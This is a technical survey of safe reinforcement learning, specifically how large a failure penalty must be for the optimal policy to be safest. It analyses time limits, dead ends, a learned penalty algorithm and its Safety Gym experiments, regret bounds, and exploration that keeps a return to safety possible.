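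Compared with four safe reinforcement learning methods that don't learn a model, the algorithm earned similar or higher rewards with far fewer failures. With M set to 0, it learned about as efficiently but failed more often. When the researchers fixed M by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer failures during training but slower progress on the task.

These results support penalizing failure in a learned model, but they don't test whether the formula gives the right threshold. The true H of these robots is unknown, and a humanoid might take more than ten steps to fall after losing its balance. The theory also requires the worst prediction, but the algorithm averages the predictions of several models because using the worst one made the agent too cautious. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) combined the same treatment of irrecoverable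 states with a separate estimate of discounted risk.

### Tasks with a time limit

Many training environments stop each episode after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes tasks that have a real deadline from tasks where the limit only makes training more convenient.

If the deadline is part of the task, the state needs to include the time left. Otherwise two situations that look identical may have different values, which breaks the Markov assumption. Pardo and colleagues describe the resulting MDP as a stack of copies of the original, one for each time step, where every action moves the agent to the next copy.

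If the state includes the clock, every policy ends the episode within T steps, where T is the time limit. All policies are therefore proper, and the slowest-policy diameter is at most T. For example, Nangue Tasse and colleagues cap episodes at 1,000 steps in their experiments with Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. If the reward range in such a task is 1 and controllability is 0.01, a penalty above 1,000/0.01 = 100,000 is sufficient.

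The clock may also lower controllability, because the agent can take a risk once instead of every time it visits a state. In the corridor where moving right can break the robot, the clock reduces C from 0.00125 to 0.001.

The designer has to decide whether running out of time counts as a failure. Pardo and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a car stuck in a queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward with probability 0.5 at each step. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a collision with probability 0.1. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit.

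If the agent is one place from the exit with one step left, it succeeds with probability 0.5 by waiting and 0.8 by overtaking. With two steps left, waiting first and overtaking only if that doesn't work succeeds with probability 0.9, compared with 0.88 for overtaking immediately. So if a designer treats missing the exit and colliding as equally bad, the "safest" policy is to overtake at the last moment.

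If only collisions count as failures, the safest policy never overtakes. This policy is optimal whenever the penalty is above 3, because overtaking on the last step raises the probability of success by 0.3 and of a collision by 0.1. With a limit of 20 steps, the general rule gives a penalty of 20/0.1 = 200. The tighter rule for tasks without positive step rewards gives a penalty of 9, after allowing for the difference between the rewards for exiting and for running out of time.

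No penalty can prevent harm that happens after the time limit. In another example from Pardo and colleagues, the agent can jump into a trap for a reward of 1 and then loses 1 at every later step. Its best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. They saw similar behaviour in a simulated hopping robot, which learned to throw itself forward at the end of the episode, when a fall would no longer affect its reward. A designer can prevent this by treating irrecoverable states as failures when time runs out, or by continuing the simulation for another H steps.

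When the time limit is used only for training, the agent should not treat it as the end of the task. Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the estimated value of the last state to the rewards collected so far, as if the episode had continued. With this method, a hopper trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. Fontanari and colleagues handle their training cutoff the same way. Such a limit does not measure the size of the environment, so using 200 as the diameter could make the penalty far too small.

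### Dead ends

A robot that falls into a pit may keep running without ever reaching its goal or an absorbing state. The pit is a dead end, and if the robot can start there, no policy is proper. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines three kinds of problem that allow dead ends.

In the simplest kind of problem with dead ends, the starting state is known and some policy is sure to reach the goal from there. Every policy that might get stuck has an infinite expected cost, so the designer doesn't need to add a penalty. Ordinary value iteration over all states fails because the cost estimates for dead ends grow without limit. A search that starts from the known state and follows the most promising actions still works, because the estimates for dead ends soon become high enough that it avoids them.

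If the agent can't always avoid dead ends, the designer can set a finite penalty P for them. Kolobov and colleagues found that simply adding P to the cost when the agent enters a dead end, then stopping the episode, can make a state with some chance of success cost more than a dead end. Suppose a state's only action costs ε(P + 1), succeeds with a small probability ε, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The state's expected cost is then ε(P + 1) + (1 − ε)P = P + ε, compared with P for a dead end.

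They therefore let the agent give up in any state for a penalty of P, which turns the problem back into an ordinary SSP. Giving up has the same effect as opening a hatch in the corridor, so the agent gives up wherever reaching the goal would cost more than P. This makes sense when P is a real price. In their example, someone has forgotten about a concert in another city and can still get there by chartering an expensive jet. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so it is reasonable to take a cheaper connecting flight and risk missing it.

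For a climb of Mount Everest, they treat the penalty as infinite. Every policy then has an infinite expected cost, so they can't use expected cost to rank policies. Instead, they rank policies by their probability of success, and use the expected cost of successful runs only to break ties. To find the best policy, they delete every action that lowers the probability of success, as in the calculation of D_safe. Then, from the policies that use only the remaining actions, they choose the one with the lowest expected cost. In this last step they adjust the transition probabilities to describe only successful runs.

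Kolobov and colleagues also claim that above some finite penalty, the optimal policies are exactly the same as with an infinite one. The probability of success is the same, but ties can be broken differently, because average cost is taken over all runs with a finite penalty and only over successful runs with an infinite one. Suppose two routes each lead with equal probability to a good state, where the agent succeeds 90% of the time, or a bad one, where it succeeds 10% of the time. Both routes succeed half the time, so the choice between them doesn't affect safety. The first route costs 10 in the bad state and nothing otherwise, and the second costs 2 in the good state and nothing otherwise. Over all runs, the average costs are 5 and 1, so the second route is optimal under a large finite penalty. Over successful runs, they are 1 and 1.8, so the first is optimal under an infinite penalty.

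If the penalty is too small, the agent may be far from safe. In one example, a risky action costs 1 and leads to a dead end half the time, while a safe action costs 3 and always succeeds. With a penalty of 4 for the dead end, both actions have an expected cost of 3, so the agent may choose either.

They say they know of no principled way to choose the penalty, but that it is usually easy to guess. In 21 benchmark planning problems, a penalty of 500 gave policies that were also optimal under the infinite penalty, and solving the finite version was at least ten times faster. Increasing the penalty to 500 million changed the running time by at most a factor of 1.5. The change was this small because a program recognized most dead ends in advance. Without such a program, the algorithm may have to raise its estimate of a dead end's cost by the cost of one step at a time until it reaches the penalty.

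A designer who knows the transition probabilities can find the dead ends by calculating the highest probability of success from each state, which is zero at a dead end. If the designer makes these states absorbing and counts them as unsafe, some policy is proper again, and the earlier rules give a sufficient penalty. In the example with two actions, the risky one saves 2 and adds 0.5 to the probability of failure, so the penalty must exceed 2/0.5 = 4.

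If the designer instead leaves the dead ends in place and uses discounting, γ determines the total cost of getting stuck. With a cost of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, that total is 100. An agent that can avoid a cost of 60 by accepting a 50% chance of getting stuck will then take the risk, because the expected cost of getting stuck is only 50.

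## Learning the penalty during training

All the rules so far need facts that a designer may not have, such as the diameter, controllability or transition probabilities of the Markov decision process. In their 2023 paper, Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead have the agent estimate the penalty during training. Most reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate the value of each state, and the difference between the highest and lowest estimates can serve as the penalty.

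### The algorithm

The algorithm keeps four running numbers, which all start at 0. R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards seen so far, and V_MIN and V_MAX are the lowest and highest state values. On every step, the agent does the following:

1. It takes an action in state s and observes the next state and the environment's own reward r.
2. It lowers R_MIN to r if r is lower, and raises R_MAX to r if r is higher.
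3. It looks up V(s), its current estimate of the value of s. It lowers V_MIN if R_MIN or V(s) is lower, and raises V_MAX if R_MAX or V(s) is higher.
4. It sets the reward for failure to V_MIN − V_MAX, or to R_MIN if that is lower.
5. If the next state is unsafe, it replaces r with the reward for failure.
6. It updates its policy and value estimates as usual.

The comparison with R_MIN in step 4 never changes the result, because V_MIN is never above R_MIN and V_MAX is never below 0. The penalty is therefore always

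P = V_MAX − V_MIN.

Starting the four numbers at 0 ensures that the reward range includes 0, as the formula requires. The numbers only move outwards, so the penalty can only grow. If a neural network briefly puts a state's value at 50 when the true value is 10, the penalty stays at 50 or more for the rest of training. Nangue Tasse and colleagues rely on this tendency to overestimate, and say they don't need to add a safety margin in practice.

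### Values in place of the diameter

To get from the formula to the algorithm, the paper multiplies out (R_MAX − R_MIN) · D and treats R_MAX · D as equal to V_MAX and R_MIN · D as equal to V_MIN. As in the proof of the formula, these are really bounds, and few tasks reach them. If the values contain only ordinary rewards, then

V_MAX − V_MIN ≤ (R_MAX − R_MIN) · D.

A penalty below the formula's value can still be large enough. In the gridworld without slips where the longest safe route takes 20 steps, the formula gives at least 22, while the tighter rule requires only a penalty above 1. Under the optimal policy, the best state is worth 1 and the worst is worth 1 − 19 · 0.1 = −0.9. The learned penalty is the difference between these values, 1.9, which is sufficient and less than a tenth of the formula's value.

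The algorithm also sets controllability to 1, which is correct in deterministic environments. In random environments, Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue, the agent will slowly raise its penalty whenever it enters an unsafe state by accident, because the accident lowers its value estimates. But an accident raises the penalty only if it pushes some estimate below the lowest one seen so far.

Suppose a robot at a junction earns 1 for reaching its goal. The short route takes one step and fails 1% of the time. The long route never fails, but its step penalties of 0.01 add up to 0.5. The long route is better only if the penalty for failing exceeds 49. Once the agent's estimates have settled, V_MAX is 1 and V_MIN is about −0.01, so the learned penalty is about 1.01 and the robot keeps taking the short route. Failures are too rare to lower the junction's value much, so it stays close to 1.

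Accidents therefore raise the penalty when some state is very dangerous under the current policy, but controllability can be low without any such state.

### Feedback between the penalty and the values

The values that determine the penalty include the penalties the agent expects to receive. A higher penalty therefore lowers the value of dangerous states, which can raise the penalty again.

Suppose that in the worst state, the agent fails on the next step with probability q and otherwise ends the episode with no further reward. The value of this state is −qP, so

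P = V_MAX + qP, which gives P = V_MAX/(1 − q).

With V_MAX = 1, the penalty settles at 2 for q = 0.5, 10 for q = 0.9 and 100 for q = 0.99. It approaches this level gradually, because the remaining gap is multiplied by q each time the value estimate catches up with the penalty. For q = 0.9, a penalty that starts at 1 reaches only 8.9 after 20 rounds.

If failure from a state is certain and V_MAX is positive, the penalty P keeps rising each time the state is visited. This is because the state is worth −P, which is lower than V_MIN = V_MAX − P. Q-learning, a standard method, moves each estimate towards the latest result by a fixed fraction of the gap, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and V_MAX = 1, every further visit to the state raises the penalty by 0.1, so ten thousand visits raise it by 1,000. Discounting doesn't prevent this growth, because the penalty comes on the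 next step.

This growth is useful when the agent can avoid failing. In a deterministic environment with a positive V_MAX, the penalty keeps rising while the agent chooses to fail, until a safe action becomes better. The growth is harmful when the agent keeps reaching irrecoverable states, because each failure there raises the penalty everywhere else. The growth slows if the agent learns to avoid these states.

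Random failures can also push the penalty above its resting point. With q = 0.5 and V_MAX = 1, the resting point is 2. If the penalty has reached 4, the estimate for the dangerous state averages −2, but seven failures in a row lower it to about −3.04. This is below the previous V_MIN of −3, so the penalty rises again. Long runs of failures are rare, so this drift is slow, but with a constant learning rate it never stops completely.

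The algorithm in the 2023 paper has no upper limit on the penalty. A designer could add one, but would then have to choose its value, and a limit that is too low brings back the original problem.

Dividing by a known controllability would make the feedback stronger. The penalty would then settle at V_MAX/(C − q), but only if q is smaller than C. With C = 0.2, one regularly visited state with a 20% chance of failure would make the penalty grow forever. A designer could avoid the feedback by training a second value estimate on ordinary rewards alone and using its range to set the penalty. That estimate would still describe only the agent's current policy, so it might miss how much reward the agent would give up by taking a safer route.

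### Tasks without positive rewards

If no reward is positive and the value estimates start at 0, V_MAX stays at 0. The penalty then equals the value of the worst state, so failing is never worse than being in that state.

In the chain-walk with p = 0, this is not enough. After the first step, R_MIN is −1, so the penalty is 1. The agent can fail immediately for a return of −1 or reach the goal for a return of −2. Failing has the higher return, so the value of s0 is −1. V_MIN therefore stays at −1 and the penalty stays at 1, although it has to exceed 2. The corridor with hatches has the same problem, because the penalty stays at 1 when it has to exceed 7.78.

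The table compares the learned penalty with the threshold it must exceed, assuming the agent's value estimates are exact for its best action. As before, the "worst rewards" are those between −1 and 0 that most favour the risky action.

| p | Original task: learned | Original task: threshold | Worst rewards: learned | Worst rewards: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.11 | 2.11 | 1.11 | 2.24 |
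| 0.25 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 2.83 |
| 0.4 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 4.67 |

When p is positive, the penalty in the original task rises towards the threshold without passing it. Fluctuations in the estimates may then push it over. With the worst rewards, the penalty is too far below the threshold for small fluctuations to do this.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested only fixed penalties in the chain-walk. They tested the learning algorithm only in tasks that give a positive reward for reaching the goal, which avoids the problem once the agent has received that reward. If a task has no positive rewards, the designer can start V_MAX at a small positive number m. In the chain with p = 0, any positive m works, because the penalty then rises until the agent stops failing. With the worst rewards and p = 0.4, the penalty settles at 1.67 + 2.5m, so m must exceed 1.2. Choosing m safely therefore again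 requires some knowledge of the environment.

### The lava gridworld

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the algorithm in their lava gridworld. The agent starts next to the lava and has to get around a wall to reach the goal. A slip replaces its chosen action with a random one. The researchers used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1, all estimates starting at 0, and a random exploratory action 10% of the time. They averaged the results over 70 runs. The paper's text gives 10,000 episodes per run, but the plots extend to 100,000.

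The experiments used slip probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. When slips were more common, the learned penalty was larger and the agent took longer, safer routes. Without slips, a relatively small penalty was enough for the agent to avoid the lava consistently. The failure rate still rose with the slip probability, which is unavoidable for an agent that starts beside the lava.

The plotted penalties lie between roughly 1 and 3, so the feedback did not cause runaway growth here. The layout helps explain this, because even with frequent slips the agent usually has an action that gives it a good chance of leaving the edge of the lava. The lower end also fits the algorithm, because after one ordinary step and one success V_MIN is at most −0.1 and V_MAX is at least 1, which makes the penalty at least 1.1. By the tighter rule, a penalty of 1.1 is enough in a deterministic grid whose longest safe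 route has no more than 20 steps.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues conclude that a more random environment requires a larger penalty, but their experiment shows only that the algorithm learns a larger one. The feedback would raise the penalty when failures become more common even if a smaller penalty still produced the safest policy. To find out whether the larger penalty is necessary, the researchers would have to try fixed penalties at each slip probability, but they compared them only at 0.25. There, the learned penalty gave a good balance between failure rate and training time.

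### A simulated robot among hazards

The main experiment uses PointGoal1-Hard, a modified task from Safety Gym. A simple robot moves across a flat area and senses the distance to nearby objects. It controls its direction and forward speed, and earns rewards for approaching and reaching a goal. When it reaches the goal, the goal moves to a new place but the obstacles don't. In the modified version, hitting a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. Other episodes end after 1,000 steps.

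The researchers compared four agents:

- TRPO (trust region policy optimization) improves its policy in steps that are small enough to keep the new policy close to the old one. It receives only the reward of −1 for a collision.
- TRPO-Minmax is the same algorithm with the learned penalty.
- TRPO-Lagrangian keeps a separate count of collisions, multiplies it by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises the weight while the average number of collisions is above a threshold.
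- CPO (constrained policy optimization) tries to keep the expected number of collisions below the threshold at every policy update.

All four used neural networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the collision threshold for the constrained methods to 0, the best value they found, and report averages over ten runs with different random seeds. The instructions they published with their code list only three seeds for the paper's experiments (0, 10 and 20).

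TRPO-Minmax had a far lower failure rate than the other three agents, but its returns were also lower. The others reached similarly high returns but collided often, and their shorter episodes suggest that they rushed towards the goal. Of those three, TRPO had the most total collisions during training and CPO the fewest. The paper plots these results over about nine million steps, without a table of final numbers.

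| Measure | TRPO-Minmax | TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO | Range of the plot's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per episode | Much lower | Relatively high | 0 to 1 |
| Average episode length | Longer | Shorter | 200 to 1,000 steps |
| Average return | Lower | Higher | −5 to 12.5 |

Nangue Tasse and colleagues say that the safer agent still learns to complete the task, and attribute its lower return to the reward for moving towards the goal. The loss may be larger than the difference in returns. The goal moves whenever the robot reaches it, so a robot that survives longer has more time to earn rewards. TRPO-Minmax earned less despite its longer episodes, so its reward per step fell by a larger proportion than its return. But Nangue Tasse and colleagues do not say whether the returns count a collision as −1 or as the learned penalty. If the returns include the learned penalty, they exaggerate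 the loss.

The researchers plot the learned penalty only for the gridworld, so the size it reached in this task is unknown. This task probably has the irrecoverable states that make the penalty grow without limit, because a robot moving quickly towards a hazard may be unable to stop.

### Other versions of the robot task

An appendix repeats the comparison with a threshold of 25, the value Safety Gym's creators used. This threshold has no effect in PointGoal1-Hard, because the first collision ends the episode and the collision count can never exceed 1. An agent that crashes in every episode still satisfies the constraint, so the repeated comparison is weak evidence of how well constrained methods work.

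The threshold does matter in the original PointGoal1, where the robot can drive through hazards and every episode lasts 1,000 steps. There, TRPO-Minmax spent less time in hazards than the other agents but struggled to earn rewards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't cover PointGoal1, because the task's unsafe states are not absorbing.

The feedback may explain this. In this task, the agent receives the penalty P on every step it spends in a hazard. If it expects k more such steps from the worst state, the value of that state is about −kP, and the penalty settles at V_MAX/(1 − k) only if k is below 1. A robot that needs five steps to drive out of a hazard has k = 5, so the penalty grows about fivefold each time the value estimates adjust to it. The penalty can become so large that even a small chance of touching a hazard outweighs any reward for moving.

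Another task, Pillar, has one large hazard between the robot and the goal. The researchers ran TRPO-Minmax with slip probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, with five seeds each. Slips had little effect on the failure rate or the return, and the researchers conclude that the method is robust to noise when the hazards have a simple layout. They did not run the other agents on this task, so the robustness may be due more to Pillar than to the learned penalty. A robot that acts many times along its route can correct a single bad action, whereas one random action moves a gridworld agent a whole cell, possibly into the lava.

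Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe the effect of noise differently in their 2024 poster. They say the Safety Gym agent learns a short or a long safe route depending on the noise level, as it does in the gridworld. They also qualify the earlier claim about completing tasks, saying that their agents solve the task when doing so does not compromise safety.

### The 2026 version

In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (*Reinforcement Learning Journal*), Nangue Tasse and colleagues still set the penalty from the range of the agent's value estimates. Their method changes only the rewards the agent receives, so it works with any base algorithm. They report that it learns safe policies in high-dimensional continuous control environments. The earlier robot tasks also fit that description.

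The 2023 algorithm uses the running minimum and maximum of the rewards, which the abstract does not mention, to keep the penalty at least as large as the range of rewards seen so far. Without them, a new agent whose estimates are all 0 would receive no penalty for its first failure, and the penalty would have no effect until the estimates spread out.

The new version applies the penalty to unsafe transitions. If such a transition doesn't end the episode, the agent may receive the penalty several times, and the feedback from the original PointGoal1 applies. Nangue Tasse and colleagues say that the method introduces no new hyperparameters, which are settings the designer has to tune, such as a fixed upper limit on the penalty. The existing settings for the learning rate and initial estimates still influence the penalty, because they affect the most extreme values the agent records.

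### Comparisons that are missing

The 2023 experiments don't show whether a well-chosen fixed penalty would work as well as a learned one. In PointGoal1-Hard, the ordinary TRPO agent in effect has a fixed penalty of 1. TRPO-Minmax's penalty is at least 1 after its first collision and rises as V_MAX grows. If V_MAX reached 10, for example, the penalty would be at least 11. The experiment therefore compares a small penalty with a larger one, and the larger one should make the agent safer whether it is learned or fixed.

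A better test would run ordinary TRPO with several fixed penalties, including the final value that TRPO-Minmax learned. If ordinary TRPO gave the same results with that value, the benefit of TRPO-Minmax would be finding a suitable penalty without a search. If TRPO-Minmax still did better, the gradual increase might itself help, perhaps because the agent can explore before the penalty for failure becomes large.

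The comparison with TRPO-Lagrangian has a similar weakness. Since each collision counts as 1 and ends the episode, the weight on collisions acts as an additional penalty. With a threshold of 0, this weight rises as long as any collisions occur and nothing lowers it, much like the penalty in TRPO-Minmax, except that the designer sets how fast it rises. If it rose too slowly, it may still have been small when training ended, but the paper does not report its size.

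A threshold of 0 is also difficult for constrained methods. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes an algorithm for strict safety constraints, argues that most existing methods suit constraints that allow some violations, and that under strict constraints they either remain unsafe or become safe but perform the task very poorly. A threshold of 0 is still a fair choice when the aim is to avoid all failures, but TRPO-Minmax also needs to be compared with stronger methods.

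One candidate is the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. Its formula uses ordinary rewards instead of value estimates, so there is no feedback and the penalty stays finite if the rewards are finite. However, the method uses a learned model, which would make it harder to compare directly with TRPO-Minmax.

Another is MaxSafe, which Fan, Zhang and colleagues present in *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning*. It looks for the highest return among the policies least likely to reach an unsafe state. It uses a form of Q-learning that also learns which actions to exclude, and they prove that this learning converges. Because MaxSafe aims directly at the safest policy, it would match the learned penalty more closely than a method with a collision threshold. In the lava gridworld, researchers could also compare both methods with the lowest possible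 failure probability, which value iteration can calculate exactly.

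## What size and penalty do to exploration

A sufficient penalty guarantees that the optimal policy is a safest policy, but it guarantees nothing about how the agent behaves before finding that policy. An agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment learns about the penalty by reaching unsafe outcomes.

### Failures before the agent has learned

In the corridor with hatches, every step has a reward of -1, and the optimal policy leaves the hatches shut if the penalty is above 7.78. But an agent that uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 and starts all its estimates at 0 will open all five hatches at least once within a few visits to each cell, whatever the penalty is. This happens because all rewards are negative, so an untried action has a higher estimate than any action the agent has tried.

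A larger penalty makes the agent repeat the mistake less often. The agent has to open the hatch in cell 1 about 15 times when P = 10, but only once when P = 100, before its estimate for the hatch falls below the value of walking to the goal.

Deliberate random exploration is worse, because random choices don't depend on the rewards. If the agent takes a random action 10% of the time, it opens a hatch on one step in thirty. Starting from cell 1, it fails in about 24% of episodes for as long as the random actions continue, even if it has already learned the optimal policy and the penalty is a million.

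Experiments show failures of both kinds. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated car trained with soft actor–critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. Each episode ended at the first safety violation, so a car that crashed lost all the reward it could have earned afterwards. The running total of violations levelled off as the car learned to avoid them, but by then it had crashed many times.

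Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, counted how many unsafe states three ordinary learners entered in two small environments. One was a grid of five islands surrounded by dangerous cells, and the other was a platform game in which the agent can't avoid falling after a bad jump.

| Learner | How it explores | Island grid | Platform game |
|---|---|---|---|
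| MBIE | Tries actions that might lie on a good route to the goal | 85 | 83 |
| ε-greedy | Takes a random action now and then | 915 | 768 |
| R-Max | Tries every action in every state | 5,016 | 542 |

All three learners faced the same rewards. In the island grid, the exploration method alone changed the number of failures by a factor of 59, so a designer who wants fewer failures during training should consider changing that method before raising the penalty.

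### Regret in tasks that never end

Size affects how much the agent loses while it learns. Researchers measure this loss by regret, the difference between what an optimal policy would have earned and what the agent did earn. In a task that never ends, the regret after T steps is

T · ρ* − Σ r_t,

where ρ* is the highest possible average reward per step and r_t is the agent's reward at step t.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer bounded this regret from both sides, and Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process*, restate their results. For rewards between 0 and 1, an algorithm called UCRL2 has a regret of at most about

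D_com · S · √(A · T),

leaving out constants and logarithms. No algorithm can do much better everywhere. For any learner, and for any sufficiently large S, A, D_com and T, there is an environment where the expected regret is at least

0.015 · √(D_com · S · A · T).

Suppose there are 100 states, 10 actions and a communicating diameter of 100. Over ten million steps, the lower bound on lost reward is 15,000 points. If the diameter is 10,000, the bound rises to 150,000. Later algorithms have closed most of the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

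UCRL2 keeps a range of models that fit the data so far and acts as if the most favourable one were true. Whenever its count of tries for some action doubles, it narrows the range and plans again. This optimism prevents the agent from overlooking a good action, but it also makes the agent treat an untested hatch as harmless.

The lower bound describes the worst environment of a given size, and many environments are far easier. Anselmi and colleagues study an agent that sets a processor's speed while jobs wait in a queue. Long queues are so unlikely that the diameter grows at least as fast as S^(S−2), which is 100 million for ten states. Yet they prove that the regret of a slightly modified UCRL2 eventually doesn't depend on the diameter or the number of states. The agent rarely encounters long queues, so they barely affect its average reward, and it doesn't need to learn much about them.

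This argument works because the penalty for a long queue is about as large as those for the processor's other problems. If the rare state had a penalty of a million, it could dominate the average reward even when visited only once in a hundred thousand steps, and the agent would have to learn to avoid it.

### Regret when the penalty is a cost

In a stochastic shortest-path problem, the agent learns over K episodes. Its regret is its total cost minus K times the optimal policy's expected cost from the starting state, and it is infinite if any episode never ends. The relevant measure of size here is B*, the optimal policy's largest expected cost from any state. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* proved that when B* is at least 1 and no step costs more than 1, every learner has a regret of at least the order of

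B* · √(S · A · K)

in some environment. Cohen and colleagues matched this bound apart from logarithms, and showed that for B* below 1 the right rate is √(B* · S · A · K).

Their algorithm itself uses a penalty based on size. It divides the agent's experience into intervals of about 8T* · log(8K) steps and adds a penalty of 8B* whenever an interval ends before the agent has reached the goal. Without this penalty, an agent that plans only to the end of the interval might incur a lower cost by waiting than by going to the goal. The designer has to supply B* and T* in advance. Tarbouriech, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Shortest Path*, reached the same leading term without either number. Xu, Wei and Chen (2026), in *OPSRL-SSP*, reached it with a learner that acts on randomly drawn models of the environment. To keep the learner optimistic, they add an imaginary state with a cost of −2B*,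 which is better than any real outcome.

A penalty for failure changes these results because it is usually the largest cost in the task. To apply the bound of Cohen and colleagues, we divide every cost by P, so that none exceeds 1, and multiply the resulting regret by P. The leading term becomes

√((B*² + P · B*) · S · A · K).

B* also includes the penalty, so if even the safest policy fails with probability F* from some state, B* is at least P · F*. In the chain-walk with p = 0.4, for example, the safest policy has an ordinary cost of 1.6 from s0 and fails 40% of the time, so B* = 1.6 + 0.4P once P is above the threshold of 2.67.

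| Penalty P | B* | √(B*² + P · B*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 41.6 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 401.6 | 750 |

The optimal policy is the same under all four penalties, but the regret bound is almost 190 times as large under the last as under the first. An irrecoverable state has an even stronger effect, because failure from it is certain, which makes B* at least P. This holds even if the optimal policy never visits that state, because B* covers every state.

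If the agent can always avoid failure, B* stops growing once the penalty P is large enough. In the corridor with hatches, it stays at 7.78. The term P · B* still grows, because the agent incurs the penalty P for each hatch it tries. Raising P from 8 to 800 therefore multiplies the bound by about seven.

These numbers come from a bound, not from measurements. Much of the growth comes from the units, since one extra failure adds P to the regret. If we divide the last column of the table by P, it falls from 1.3 to 0.75, so the bound gives no reason to expect more failures under a larger penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured slower convergence with large penalties in the lava gridworld, but convergence time is a different quantity from regret.

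The bounds also contain a second term that, apart from logarithms, doesn't depend on the number of episodes. Its size varies greatly with the method of proof. In the corridor with P = 800, ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term in Cohen and colleagues' bound is larger than the first until the agent has completed more than 10^21 episodes. In Tarbouriech and colleagues' bound, the first term becomes larger after fewer than 400. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the part of their second term that grows when B* is very small compared with the largest cost is an artefact of their analysis.

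A designer should set the penalty a reasonable margin above the threshold, but not a thousand times higher. The extra penalty would leave the optimal policy unchanged and make the guarantees about learning much weaker.

### Exploring only where the agent can return

The bound of Jaksch, Ortner and Auer is uninformative for a task with an absorbing unsafe state, because the communicating diameter is infinite when the agent can't leave a state. Shortest-path problems avoid this by starting a new episode after each failure, which is reasonable in a simulator but not when the failure destroys a real robot.

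Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that the usual theory of exploration assumes the environment is communicating, a property they call ergodicity. This assumption fails for most physical systems, which would break before they had explored much. They instead turn the assumption into a rule that the agent may explore only in ways that keep a return possible, a property called returnability.

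Their algorithm searches among policies that it can guarantee to be safe in this sense and picks one that favours exploration. Because of this restriction, the chosen policy may explore more slowly than the best safe one. In simulations that included exploring Martian terrain, the method explored better than classical methods. An earlier algorithm by Delage and Mannor also offered safety guarantees, but Moldovan and Abbeel point out that these are accurate only if the agent is already nearly certain about the transitions.

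The agent needs considerable prior knowledge. According to Roderick and colleagues, Moldovan and Abbeel assume it knows a function that gives each state's transitions from that state's observable features. Their method represents size as a region rather than a number. If the agent can reach every state in the region from its start and return from each, it can travel between any two, so the region's communicating diameter is finite even though the whole environment's is not.

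*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines returnability with a statistical model that uses measurements at nearby states to predict how safe an unvisited state is. The agent starts in a set of states known to be safe. It then visits states where a measurement might let it add others to the set, and it enters a new state only if it can get back.

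Wachi and Sui's SNO-MDP algorithm builds on this method. Each state has an unknown safety value, which must stay above a threshold. The designer must supply the transitions, a few safe starting states, a statistical description of how the safety value varies, and a limit L on how fast it can change with distance. If the agent is confident that a state exceeds the threshold by at least 0.2, and L is 0.1 per metre, it can be equally confident that every state within two metres meets the threshold. The agent first expands its safe region this way, then looks for the highest reward inside it.

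With a probability that the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and after a limited time its policy is close to the best safe one. Apart from factors that come from the statistical model, this time is proportional to

N · D / ε²,

where N is the number of states the agent could safely reach, D is the diameter and ε is the accuracy with which it must learn the safety values. The product N · D allows for one trip across the region for every state. On a grid with 20 cells on each side it is at most 15,200 with the usual diameter, but nearly 160,000 with the diameter as Wachi and Sui print it.

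Exploring the whole safe region may be unnecessary. Wachi and Sui therefore add a test that stops exploration when the agent would stay inside its safe region even if every uncertain state outside turned out to be as rewarding as possible. They tried this on real Martian terrain, counting slopes above 25 degrees as unsafe. Without the test, the algorithm earned 49% of the reward that an agent with complete knowledge earned. Adding the test raised this to 78%, and a more practical version reached 81%.

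Neither the proposed algorithm nor the earlier ones used for comparison took any unsafe action. This supports the general approach but doesn't strictly test the theorem, because the experiments used a constant confidence margin instead of the one the theorem requires.

**Practising on something similar.** Neither of these last two methods allows for random transitions. Roderick and colleagues do, in an algorithm called ASE. They compare the agent to a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet above the ground before crossing between two towers. The designer tells the agent which state–action pairs resemble one another and how closely. The agent also needs the following:

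- all the rewards, including which actions are immediately dangerous;
- a set of safe actions to start from, within which it can move freely;
- a positive number τ such that every possible transition has a probability of at least τ;
- for every return path it may need, something similar that it can already practise safely.

The agent needs τ because trials alone can't rule out a very rare accident.

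With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action and does noticeably worse than the best safe policy on only a limited number of steps. Roderick and colleagues stress that a guarantee for each separate step would be much weaker. An agent with a 99.9% chance of being safe on each step stays safe for 1,000 steps only 37% of the time, and for 10,000 steps almost never.

Size affects exploration through the communication time H_com, the number of steps within which the agent can get from any state in a region to any other with probability at least one half. It is within a factor of two of the region's communicating diameter. An agent that needs D steps on average arrives within 2D steps at least half the time. Conversely, an agent that makes attempts of H_com steps and succeeds at least half the time needs at most two attempts on average.

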